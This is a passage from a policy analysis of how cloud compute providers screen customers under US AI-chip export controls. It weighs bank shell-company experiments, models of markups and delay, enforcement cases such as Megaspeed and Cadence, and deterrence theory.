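Banks have more to lose than incorporation firms, since regulators have fined some of them billions of dollars. Findley, Nielson and Sharman therefore tested banks too, in *Banking bad?* (2024). They registered a dozen real companies and asked for corporate bank accounts. The companies in Australia and New Zealand were the neutral baseline. Others were in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles (tax havens), Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh (corruption risk), or Pakistan (terrorism-financing risk).

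*Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), an earlier draft of the study, explains that the researchers' emails contained no false statements, partly because lying to a bank can be a crime. The researchers set the stated revenue at $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. They sent 15,563 requests to about 5,000 banks and received 3,532 replies, or 22.7 percent. About 75 percent of the banks had also ignored a harmless test inquiry, so the low reply rate doesn't mean that banks were screening out three-quarters of applicants.

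According to the description of the replication data for the published study, banks were "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. The amount of money on offer made no real difference. Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but Findley and colleagues found that banks replied, offered an account and properly identified the owner at nearly the same rates for high-risk and low-risk companies. In the draft, the two strongest warning signs, a Pakistani registration and an insistence on secrecy, led banks to refuse more often but not to ask more questions.

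*Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2021) reports that, among replies from financial institutions that asked for identification, about a third did not specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's. A bank that accepts the passport of whoever sent the email may not have identified the person who controls the company.

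The researchers favor the explanation that bank clerks apply the same standard procedure to nearly everyone who opens a corporate account. If this is right, requiring compute providers to use their judgment about risky customers may change little. Requiring them to demand the beneficial owner's passport from every large customer could work better, because they would only have to follow a different procedure.

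The experiments show that first contact is a weak filter, even in an industry with decades of practice. They don't show how much criminal money banks stop, because they measured only replies to unsolicited emails. A bank that seems careless in its first reply may still ask hard questions before it opens the account or notice something odd afterwards.

### The customers who are most likely to lie

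The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, made a more general objection when the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for cloud customers in 2024. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* argued that "these bad actors are not going to play by the rules" and would use stolen payment details, false identities, networks of shell companies, or accounts that someone else had already verified. The customers the government most wanted to find would therefore be the most likely to evade the checks.

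A check's overall error rate can understate the problem when most of the people it misses are determined misusers. Suppose that eight of ten misusers are careless and two are determined, and that a check catches 90 percent of the careless ones but only 20 percent of the determined ones. On average it catches 7.6 of the ten, but it misses 1.6 of the two determined misusers. If those two are the ones planning something serious, the check has mostly failed.

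ITIF also pointed out that some attackers break into a legitimate customer's account instead of opening their own. No identity check at sign-up can stop them, since the customer who signed up was genuine. ITIF doubted that the proposal would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

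Customers can also evade checks that are restricted to foreigners. ITIF argued that a foreign customer can simply claim to be American, so a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone. Checking everyone means examining documents remotely, in many languages, which most cloud companies aren't equipped to do well.

The objection seems largely right for hackers who need only a few ordinary servers. They can choose from many sellers and easily try again if one refuses them. Checks will still stop careless hackers, which may be worth the expense, but the same checks are unlikely to do much to block a foreign intelligence service.

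### Large clusters have few sellers

A developer who wants to train a leading AI model can't pay for a $50 million training run with a stolen credit card. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on compute providers' role in AI regulation, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note that the cost of building large data centers has concentrated the industry, and that far fewer companies can host training runs that large than there are banks.

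That reduces n in the formula. If only three providers can supply the cluster and each independently refuses a barred customer 90 percent of the time, the customer's chance of getting access is 27 percent instead of 65 percent. The providers should also refuse barred customers more than 90 percent of the time, because they have longer to check them. Egan and Heim observe that a contract often fixes the total computing power at the start, so the provider can finish its checks before it supplies any.

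False alarms also become manageable. Suppose a provider has 100 customers for very large clusters, and again 10 are misusers. The same check now flags 9 misusers and about 2 innocent customers, few enough for the provider to investigate each company thoroughly.

Because there are few sellers, one company can also impose a condition on many others. Nvidia makes most of the chips these providers want. In November 2026, before the new federal rule took effect, it was cracking down on overseas rentals to Chinese customers, and its cloud partners faced a 51 percent non-Chinese quota, as Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Such a quota limits Chinese access without blocking it, but it shows how much leverage a dominant supplier has.

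The weak point in this reply is that some of the few sellers are Chinese. Heim and colleagues include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the world's largest data-center operators. A Chinese developer refused by every American provider can still ask these companies, which have little reason to help enforce American policy, though they may be short of good chips. Some developers also own their data centers, so no outside provider can refuse them. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover this internal use, but self-screening is a weak barrier.

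### Access that a provider can switch off

The other reply to ITIF is that a provider can correct a mistaken approval by cutting off the renter when their lies come to light, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip. Egan and Heim add that a few chips sent to China could be combined with others already there into a larger cluster.

When access is rented, a provider can have repeated chances to identify a barred customer who has got in. Suppose it has an independent 20 percent chance each month of discovering who the customer is. The customer then has an 80 percent chance of staying undiscovered for one month, but only about a 26 percent chance of lasting the six months that its training run needs (0.8⁶). The largest projects tend to face the greatest risk of discovery because they take a long time, while a hacker who needs one afternoon faces very little.

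Rescreening a customer works only if the provider learns something new. If it runs the same search of the same registry every month, a shell company that passed in January will pass in June. New information could come from a tip, another provider, or the customer's own behavior. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably use information they already have to distinguish large-scale training from running finished models, and to measure how much computing power each uses. Providers can't verify finer details, such as what data a customer trains on, without seeing the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that customers may try to disguise their work, and that making the methods robust to this is an unsolved problem.

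Blocking rentals completely has a drawback, because a provider can revoke a renter's access, but a refused renter may instead buy chips that nobody can switch off. A week after the November 2026 rule took effect, GPU Mart, which sells Nvidia's B300 chips, said the rule had driven a surge in sales (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). This is weak evidence, since a seller has an interest in making its goods sound popular, but it is what one would expect.

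The physical route is already large. More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At a rough 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The rule clearly had some effect on rentals, but this figure doesn't measure how much access it has blocked, because it combines delays with cancellations and a customer that cancels in one place may rent or buy in another.

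### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

The November rule lets a data center abroad supply companies from the listed countries with chips that have a total TPP of up to 12,000,000 without a license. By Nvidia's published speeds, an H200 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the limit allows 757 of them. It allows 333 of the newer B200s, at about 36,000 each, or about 200 B300s, at up to 60,000 each.

As an illustration of how much training this allows, H200s at the limit can perform 750,000 trillion operations a second (12,000,000 divided by 16) on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At top speed, they would perform 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. But chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, and at 40 percent of top speed the total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁴. Training with 8-bit numbers could double that. B300s at the same limit would perform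 about a third fewer operations than H200s in 16-bit training, because their high TPP comes from their speed on 4-bit numbers.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer with the full allowance of H200s would need more than two years to match that in 16-bit training, or about 13 months in 8-bit. Reaching the reporting threshold in President Biden's AI order, 10²⁶ operations, would take more than ten years in 16-bit or five in 8-bit. So the limit, if operators enforce it, would keep anyone from training a leading model in one such data center.

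It would not have stopped every important model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its December 2024 model, V3, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which is about as fast as the H200 for this purpose. The same run would take about five months on 757 H200s, and better training methods would shorten that.

The limit applies to all of a data center's customers from the listed countries combined, so ten Chinese companies in one building can't each have 757 chips. But unlinked data centers each have their own allowance, and ITIF warned in 2024 that misusers could stay just below any threshold. Scattered chips are less useful for training a single large model, which Heim and colleagues describe as requiring chips in the same place, but they work well for running many copies of a finished model.

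### Whether blocking the largest uses is enough

If the aim is to keep certain developers from training the most advanced models, blocking the largest uses of compute mostly achieves it, because those customers are the easiest to detect, have the fewest alternatives and need access for the longest time.

It does much less to restrict what people do with existing models. A server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. Under the November limit, a customer could therefore run about 94 copies of such a model in one data center, and each copy can handle many requests at once. The customer could use them to look for software flaws or write propaganda without training anything. Egan and Heim deliberately excluded running finished models from their scheme and suggested other safeguards, such as intelligence monitoring,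 for dangerous models that need little computing power.

A government could lower the threshold to cover these smaller uses, but it would then be screening thousands of customers instead of a hundred, with many more false alarms. Barred customers would also have more providers to try.

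## Raising costs and causing delay

A barred customer who finds a willing provider has often paid more, waited longer or settled for fewer chips than an ordinary customer would. Screening can therefore hold back developers it fails to block. The effect depends largely on whether they pay an extra cost once or for every hour of computing power they rent.

### What it costs to get through

A broker that rents chips in its own name and passes them on to a customer has to charge enough to cover its expenses and its risk of prosecution. If it charges by the chip-hour, the customer pays this markup throughout training.

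The customer may also have to accept a smaller cluster. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, signed a deal to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in China, according to Bloomberg documents described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents.

The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that, after the United States announced the November rule, Moonshot dropped a much larger deal, worth $150 million, to use Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, in an Indonesian data center. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) gives a late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 of them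 for a year.

A customer can try to combine several small clusters, but training is less efficient on scattered chips. As an illustration, if the chips did 70 percent as much useful work per hour as they would in one building, each unit of work would cost 43 percent more at the same hourly rent.

Finding a new supplier takes time. Two weeks before the rule came out, Moonshot was reportedly seeking remote access to Nvidia chips through European neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). A developer in this position has to negotiate a contract, arrange payment and move its data before it can train anything.

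A customer who gains access by giving a false description may lose it partway through a training run and have to find another provider. If each month of training carries a 10 percent chance of a cut-off, and each cut-off delays the run by two months, a run that needs six months of training will take 1.2 months longer on average. The customer could keep a second provider in reserve, but would have to pay for that too.

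### Costs that fade and costs that recur

Setting up a shell company, finding a broker and learning which documents a provider accepts are mostly one-off costs. Brokers' margins, inefficient clusters and the danger of a cut-off recur with each unit of computing power. If a customer has a budget B, pays a set-up cost F, and then pays a markup m on the normal price p, the computing power it gets is

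(B − F) / (p(1 + m))

A set-up cost of $5 million takes a tenth of a $50 million budget but only a hundredth of a $500 million budget. A 50 percent markup cuts the computing power that either budget can buy by a third. The set-up cost also matters less if the customer uses the same route for several models, while the markup applies to every one.

Schemes that mostly check documents when a customer opens an account may greatly inconvenience a new customer but then cost it almost nothing for years. A government can make set-up costs recur by repeatedly finding and closing the routes used to evade screening. If a shell company is useful for only six months, its owner has to keep paying for new ones.

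### Converting a markup into a delay

A markup can be converted into time with a simple model. Suppose a buyer's budget is fixed, and the computing power that it buys at the normal price doubles every T months. If it buys an amount C today, it will buy C × 2^(t/T) after t months. A buyer who pays a markup m gets only 1/(1 + m) as much at any moment. To obtain C, this buyer has to wait until the growth cancels the markup:

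2^(t/T) = 1 + m

Taking logarithms gives the lag:

t = T × log₂(1 + m)

With a 50 percent markup and a six-month doubling time, the lag is 6 × log₂(1.5), or about 3.5 months. The table shows the lag in months for other illustrative values.

| Markup | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
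| 100% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 400% | 13.9 | 27.9 | 55.7 |

The same markup causes a shorter delay when computing power is getting cheaper quickly, because falling prices offset the markup sooner. Doubling the markup less than doubles the delay. In the first column, going from 50 to 100 percent adds only 2.5 months.

The model's assumptions often fail. For example, a fixed budget might not buy more computation over time. The Business Times reports that renting a B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026, and $7.19 on November 24. The same money therefore bought about 37 percent fewer hours on this chip than a year earlier. If prices stayed that high, a buyer paying a markup could never catch up just by waiting. It would have to raise more money, switch to better-value chips, or find a way to train with less computation.

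A 50 percent markup on compute raises costs but doesn't delay a developer that can get the extra money from a rich parent company or a government. Other developers can partly compensate with better algorithms.

The model also applies the markup to all the buyer's computing power. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up about 23 percent of China's total in 2026. If a developer spent 23 percent of its budget abroad and paid a 50 percent markup on that part only, it would lose about 8 percent of its computing power. With a doubling time of 12 months, its lag would be 1.4 months instead of seven. Even if it lost the foreign part entirely and couldn't spend the money elsewhere, the lag would be 4.5 months. A developer that rents nearly everything abroad would be delayed far longer.

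Estimating the lag from black-market chip prices can greatly overstate it, because those prices apply to only part of what Chinese developers need. Developers can also use chips they already own, rent elsewhere and learn from other people's models. In November, sellers in China offered B300 servers for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Putting that ratio into the formula with a 12-month doubling time gives a lag of 28 to 31 months. But DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were roughly three to six months behind the best American models, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026).

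### Moonshot's longer gaps between models

The most direct recent report of a delay concerns Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prioritizes overseas providers. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

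If a release takes a fixed amount of computation, and computation limits the schedule, doubling the gap means Moonshot expects to have about half as much computing power. In the formula, this is equivalent to a 100 percent markup. But the formula gives a constant lag because it assumes that the reduced supply keeps growing at the old rate. If the gap stayed at 12 months and each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would fall six months further behind its old schedule with each release, reaching 18 months after three.

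This is an anonymous account of what a company expects in the worst case, and no such delay has happened yet. Moonshot might find other providers or keep some access below the rule's threshold. It was also short of computing power before the rule existed, so some of its future delays would probably have happened without the rule. In July 2026, it paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because a surge in demand exceeded its capacity, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

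Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed that date, the Business Times reports. Safeguards against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one) were partly responsible. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year. The rule could be responsible only for delay beyond that point. One source said that the new computing restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

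A company may also lose less capability than the delay of its flagship model suggests. In the same week as the report, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the company has recovered some of the capability it would have gained from its planned three-trillion-parameter model.

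### Screening and the rest of the chip controls

Most of the increase in the black-market price of a B300 server in China, which is sometimes treated as a measure of how well US policy is working, came before the November rule. The price was about 4 million yuan (roughly $550,000) in late 2025, according to TechNews 科技新報's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) reports that by June it was over $1.1 million, against about $400,000 in the United States, and attributes the rise mainly to US action against smuggling routes. On November 9, ten days before the rule took effect, Downing put the price of a B300 "rack" at $2.8 million. Quotes since then have ranged from $3 million to $3.4 million, so the rule can explain at most the last part of the increase.

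Rental prices are more informative. B300 rents inside China have risen nearly 10 percent since mid-November, while US rents fell 7 percent between late October and late November, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports. Together, these changes raised Chinese rents relative to American ones by about 18 percent. If all of that were a lasting markup caused by the rule, the formula would give a lag of about 1.4 months with a six-month doubling time, or 2.9 months with a 12-month one.

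Ronit Jain, who runs the computing exchange Liquid Compute, told The Business Times that prices outside China were falling because data centers in Asia had spare capacity. They had counted on Chinese customers and were now trying to sell that capacity to Americans. This is good evidence that restricting customers affects prices, because the chips were already in place and only the choice of renters had changed. Still, US prices had begun to fall in October, and 方 attributes the price rise in China partly to customers who could no longer buy servers and rented instead.

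Even an estimate that isolated the rule's effect would not show what customer checks achieve, because a company that openly calls itself Moonshot loses access as soon as its provider obeys the rule. Checks make a difference when a barred company pretends to be someone else. Moonshot dropped the Indonesian deal within days of the announcement, probably because the provider already knew who it was. The rule also separately required a license for chips going to Indonesia, so the data center might have had trouble getting them even for an Indonesian customer.

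Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since told partners in Southeast Asia it is temporarily suspending shipments. Permitted customers there will also have to wait. To isolate the effect of screening, a researcher could compare data centers that already have their chips and must obey the same prohibition, but screen their customers with different degrees of care. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

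### A price shock that lasted four months

Better evidence on how long such costs last comes from a very different market, methamphetamine. In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make the drug. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects using data from California. The drug's price tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, admissions for treatment by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent.

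The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were approaching their earlier levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce.

Producers' ability to change suppliers probably explains part of the recovery. The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* reported that federal drug officials began requiring makers of one ingredient to keep detailed sales records and report all their buyers. Illegal producers then switched to cold tablets containing a similar ingredient, whose makers did not have to keep such records. The screening was apparently strict enough to drive producers away from the first ingredient, but they had to learn to use the tablets only once.

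Other studies of ingredient controls are more favorable. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni) reviewed twelve studies by James Cunningham and his colleagues, which associated the controls with lower drug purity and fewer hospital and treatment admissions. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that later state laws on over-the-counter medicines reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent. But counting laboratories can mislead, because larger producers may replace small ones. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a Czech study, found that organized crime became more involved after regulation there, and concluded that such controls do not necessarily suppress the market.

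Advanced chips are much harder to replace than cold tablets, because few companies can make them and a large data center takes a long time to build. In this respect, the market for computing power is more like the Australian heroin market around 2000, when police may have helped to cause a severe shortage. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* attributes the shortage to unusual conditions, including a few highly centralized import networks and an isolated island market. Computing power also comes from a few large suppliers, but a renter can use a data center on any continent.

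So a shock to computing power should last longer than four months, though it may still fade. The price changes reported in late November and early December 2026 come from the first two weeks of the new rule. A similar measurement in 1995 would have been taken when methamphetamine was near its peak price, before the recovery. Measuring prices again after four months and after 18 months would be a much better test of whether the effect lasts.

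### What a delay is worth

If screening does delay a developer by 3.5 months, the delay is most useful when someone else uses the time. For example, a new model might be able to find flaws in widely used software. If defenders get it first and repair 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month, they will have repaired about 31 percent after 3.5 months and 72 percent after a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even a temporary obstacle can permanently reduce the damage. If the defenders don't use the model, the attackers will find the same flaws 3.5 months later.

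Delay can also matter if a government cares about its country's lead. For a developer that is three to six months behind, another 3.5 months would be a large increase in the gap. But a lead is useful only if the leading country uses it, perhaps to negotiate or to test its own models more carefully without falling behind.

Delay helps much less if a capability is dangerous whenever it arrives and nobody is building a defense. Suppose a model that can help design a biological weapon would pose a constant risk for the next 20 years. Postponing it by 3.5 months would avoid about 1.5 percent of that risk. The computing power needed to train it will also probably keep getting cheaper. If the cost halves every year, it will fall to an eighth in three years, and a 50 percent markup will then hardly matter to anyone who could afford the original price. A government worried about one fixed capability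 therefore needs to block access or build a defense more than it needs to raise the price.

### Whether higher costs speed up Chinese chips

The main objection to raising costs is that it encourages barred developers to build alternatives the US government can't control. Egan and Heim argued that easy access to American computing power makes developers more dependent on American software, such as Nvidia's, and gives them less reason to develop their own. A markup weakens that dependence. There is already some evidence for the objection. 方 relays Reuters reporting that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets toward Chinese chips.

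Domestic chips also limit how much delay a markup can cause. If a developer could do the same work on Chinese chips for twice the normal price, it wouldn't pay a broker more than that. The markup could not exceed 100 percent, so the lag in the formula could not exceed one doubling time. Each improvement in Chinese chips would lower this limit.

The Chinese government seems to want companies to switch to domestic chips anyway. 快科技 reported in June that officials were already encouraging companies to use domestic alternatives to reduce the risks of American bans. Easier access to foreign data centers might therefore have slowed the switch a little, but it probably would not have prevented it. How much companies would spend on domestic chips is less clear, because a company that can rent good chips abroad has a reason to ignore official encouragement.

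A better reply is that Chinese manufacturers can't quickly make enough chips, even with more money. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100, itself an older chip. A developer would need between two and four of them to replace one H100, not counting any performance lost by connecting more chips together. AI companies also compete with makers of phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer. Larger orders from Tencent will help pay for new factories, but those factories won't produce chips in time to train a model in early 2027.

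The objection is therefore stronger over ten years than over two. Its strength also depends on the size of the markup. A developer facing a 10 percent markup will probably keep renting, since moving its software to different chips also costs money. A developer that expects to lose foreign access altogether has to prepare for that now, and once it has paid to switch, it has little reason to return to American chips.

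## Deterring through legal risk

A violation that is cheap and likely to succeed may still be a bad idea if it could lead to a ruinous fine or a prison sentence. This risk deters someone only if a court or regulator can reach them and they believe that it might.

### When a violation pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that offenders weigh gains against losses, much as other people do when they choose a job. In its simplest form, a violation pays if

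B > c + qL

This is the earlier formula for a barred customer, but it omits the chance that the attempt fails. B is the benefit, c is the extra cost, q is the chance of punishment, and L is the loss from punishment.

Suppose a barred customer would gain $10 million from renting chips, getting around the checks costs an extra $2 million, and the penalty is $50 million. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $5 million. The violation then costs $7 million on average, which is less than the gain. At 20 percent, the expected penalty rises to $10 million and the total cost to $12 million, so the customer would expect to lose money. The break-even point is 16 percent.

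Doubling the penalty to $100 million while keeping the chance at 10 percent would have the same effect as doubling the chance. Becker noted that raising a fine costs a government much less than catching more offenders. But a company can't pay more than it owns. A shell company with $1 million in assets can lose only $1 million, so the violation would be profitable even if punishment were certain. A larger fine would make no difference unless it fell on the people behind the company.

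### Why the chance of being caught matters more

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Much of the best evidence concerned policing. Putting more officers where crime was concentrated tended to reduce it, while lengthening already long prison sentences did little. Becker had discussed the same pattern and inferred that offenders must like taking risks. A simpler explanation is that people care less about the distant future, so they give less weight to the later years of a long sentence.

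This finding probably applies only partly to companies. A teenager stealing a car doesn't look up the sentence first, but a cloud company's lawyers read about large settlements, so the severity of the penalty may matter more to companies than to street offenders. But a large fine may not deter a salesperson, who may collect a commission this quarter for approving a doubtful customer while the shareholders pay the fine years later. Companies also have no obvious equivalent of a visible police patrol, and learn about enforcement from the news and from the questions that regulators and suppliers ask them. The research on policing is therefore a reason to work on detection first, but a government can't use it to work out how many audits it needs.

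### The Bank of Boston's small fine

The closest precedent in customer screening is the 1985 Bank of Boston case that Egan and Heim cite. The bank pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.22 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks. Its $500,000 fine was about 0.04 percent of that amount.

Other banks probably reported so much more afterwards because they realized that regulators had started to enforce a rule that nearly all of them were breaking, so the chance of punishment had risen for everyone. The size of the fine can't explain the increase, but the embarrassment of a criminal conviction may also have contributed.

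Many bank customers instead turned to structuring, which means splitting transactions to stay below the reporting threshold, and in 1986 Congress made this a crime in itself. Compute providers that start enforcing a threshold should expect some customers to split their orders in the same way.

A small fine doesn't always have such a large effect. In 2006, the server maker Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid the Justice Department $150,000, as Fortune (2026) reports. Twenty years later, prosecutors charged one of its founders with helping to smuggle servers to China. This doesn't prove that the fine failed to deter, because the 2006 case named none of the founders and the 2026 indictment doesn't charge the company. But a $150,000 fine gave anyone at a large server maker little reason to turn down a big order.

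### Who has something to lose

A developer in Beijing may have little to fear from an American court, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. If the developer's managers are careful about where they travel, q is close to zero, and only the extra cost c deters the developer.

Intermediaries usually have more to lose than the customer and less to gain. Suppose a broker would earn $1 million for renting the chips in its own name and faces the same $50 million penalty. On average, the broker loses money once the chance of punishment exceeds 2 percent. If the customer in the worked case faced that penalty itself, it would carry on until the chance reached 16 percent.

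The customer can respond by paying the broker more. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the broker needs at least $5 million to cover the expected penalty. A customer who values the computing power at $10 million more than it costs can afford that, so the legal risk only raises the price. At 20 percent, the broker would need $10 million, which leaves the customer no gain and no reason to make the deal. The government has then stopped the customer even though it cannot arrest the customer's own employees. In practice, some brokers would refuse at a lower chance of punishment, because few people are willing to risk prison for a fee that only covers the expected penalty.

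U.S. authorities can easily reach some intermediaries because they live in the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a naturalized citizen in Texas who pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips, could lose his citizenship and face deportation, according to CyberScoop.

American suppliers can also put pressure on a foreign company. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) described the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-center company suspected of export violations. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Prosecutors still had not announced any charges when the departments issued their statement on November 17, 2026.

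Losing access to Nvidia chips may hurt a data-center company more than a fine would. Megaspeed lost Nvidia as a supplier within about a month of the request for records, much faster than a trial would have taken. This required no proof of wrongdoing, so an innocent company could lose its supplier the same way.

### How a question creates an offense

If a provider asks nothing, a barred customer may be able to rent chips without lying to anyone. If the provider asks where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, the customer must tell the truth or lie. Lying would normally breach the rental contract and may also be a crime, depending on the country and on who receives the false statement. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime. This matters under the January 2026 rule because exporters pass information about remote users to the Bureau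 of Industry and Security (BIS).

A lie can be easier to prove than the violation it was meant to hide. Prosecutors may never find out where a server ended up or what a customer trained on it, but they can compare a signed declaration with a company's ownership records. Other countries can also punish lies without enforcing American export law. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore opened its own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations connected to server purchases.

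Screening also changes what a provider can say in its own defense. Under some export controls, ignorance is no excuse, so a company that exports controlled goods to a party on the Entity List without a license breaks the rules even if it didn't know who the buyer was. Other controls, including the new one on data centers, depend on "knowledge". According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), that term has included "reason to know" and awareness of a high probability since 1996. If a provider's files contain an ownership chart that traces a customer to Shenzhen, the provider will find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the customer's Chinese ownership.

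For a long time, this broad definition led to few large penalties. Then, in July 2025, the chip-design company Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Without naming the company, Morgan Lewis describes the settlement as the first of its kind to rest on the exporter's "reason to know". Lawyers for other companies now have to assume that BIS will penalize a company for what it should have worked out.

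Liability can also begin after a sale. A provision called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to use, store, finance or service an item if they know that someone has violated the export rules in connection with it. A data center operator that learns its chips arrived illegally therefore can't just keep running them.

### Whether it pays not to ask

These rules could encourage providers to ask customers as little as possible. Suppose a provider earns $4 million in profit from barred customers who hide their identities. If it investigates them, it must either give up the money or break the law knowingly. If it doesn't, it keeps the money but risks a $50 million penalty for willful blindness. Not investigating is more profitable on average as long as the chance of that penalty is below 8 percent.

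American law can punish a provider that lacked actual knowledge of a violation. If it couldn't, the chance of punishment would be close to zero. BIS's general guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind", but it also says that an exporter who sees no warning signs has no duty to verify what its customer says. A provider that asks a few bland questions and notices nothing may therefore be legally safer than one that investigates, finds something ambiguous and accepts the customer anyway.

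BIS has partly dealt with this by treating some missing answers as warning signs. In its May 2025 guidance, which Morgan Lewis quotes, BIS tells chip suppliers to be suspicious if they can't determine where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, or if a cloud company can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. A cloud company that has never asked its users may have trouble buying chips. BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts of capacity, because they could provide enough computing power to train AI models.

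A provider can still do the minimum by having every customer sign a statement that its parent isn't in a listed country. Morgan Lewis warns that such boilerplate can't outweigh other signs of a violation. But those signs matter only if the provider or an investigator finds them, and the provider has little reason to look. Morgan Lewis recommends a written procedure for judging when a violation is highly probable, so that a provider that makes an honest mistake can show it applied the same criteria to every customer.

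Providers would have a stronger reason to ask about their customers if they could be punished for not asking. The Bank of Boston's offense was failing to file reports, and nobody had to prove that the money came from crime. Egan and Heim's scheme could work similarly because it lists the information a provider has to collect. A provider with no identity number on file for a beneficial owner would have broken the rule, whatever it suspected. The November rule has no such list, so BIS may have to argue in each case what counts as "robust due diligence". But violators could learn from a list exactly which documents to forge, and frightened providers may report far too many customers.

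### The cases of 2025 and 2026

In their November statement, the two departments counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations of alleged chip smuggling since President Trump returned to office. The defendants allegedly shipped hardware or tried to. No one seems to have been publicly prosecuted for lying in order to rent computing power. The table gives the timing of four chip cases and the Cadence settlement.

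| Defendant | Conduct | When | Legal step | Time since the conduct ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems | Sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | 2015–2021 | Guilty plea and settlement, July 2025 | About 4 years |
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | October 2024–May 2025 | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | 5 months |
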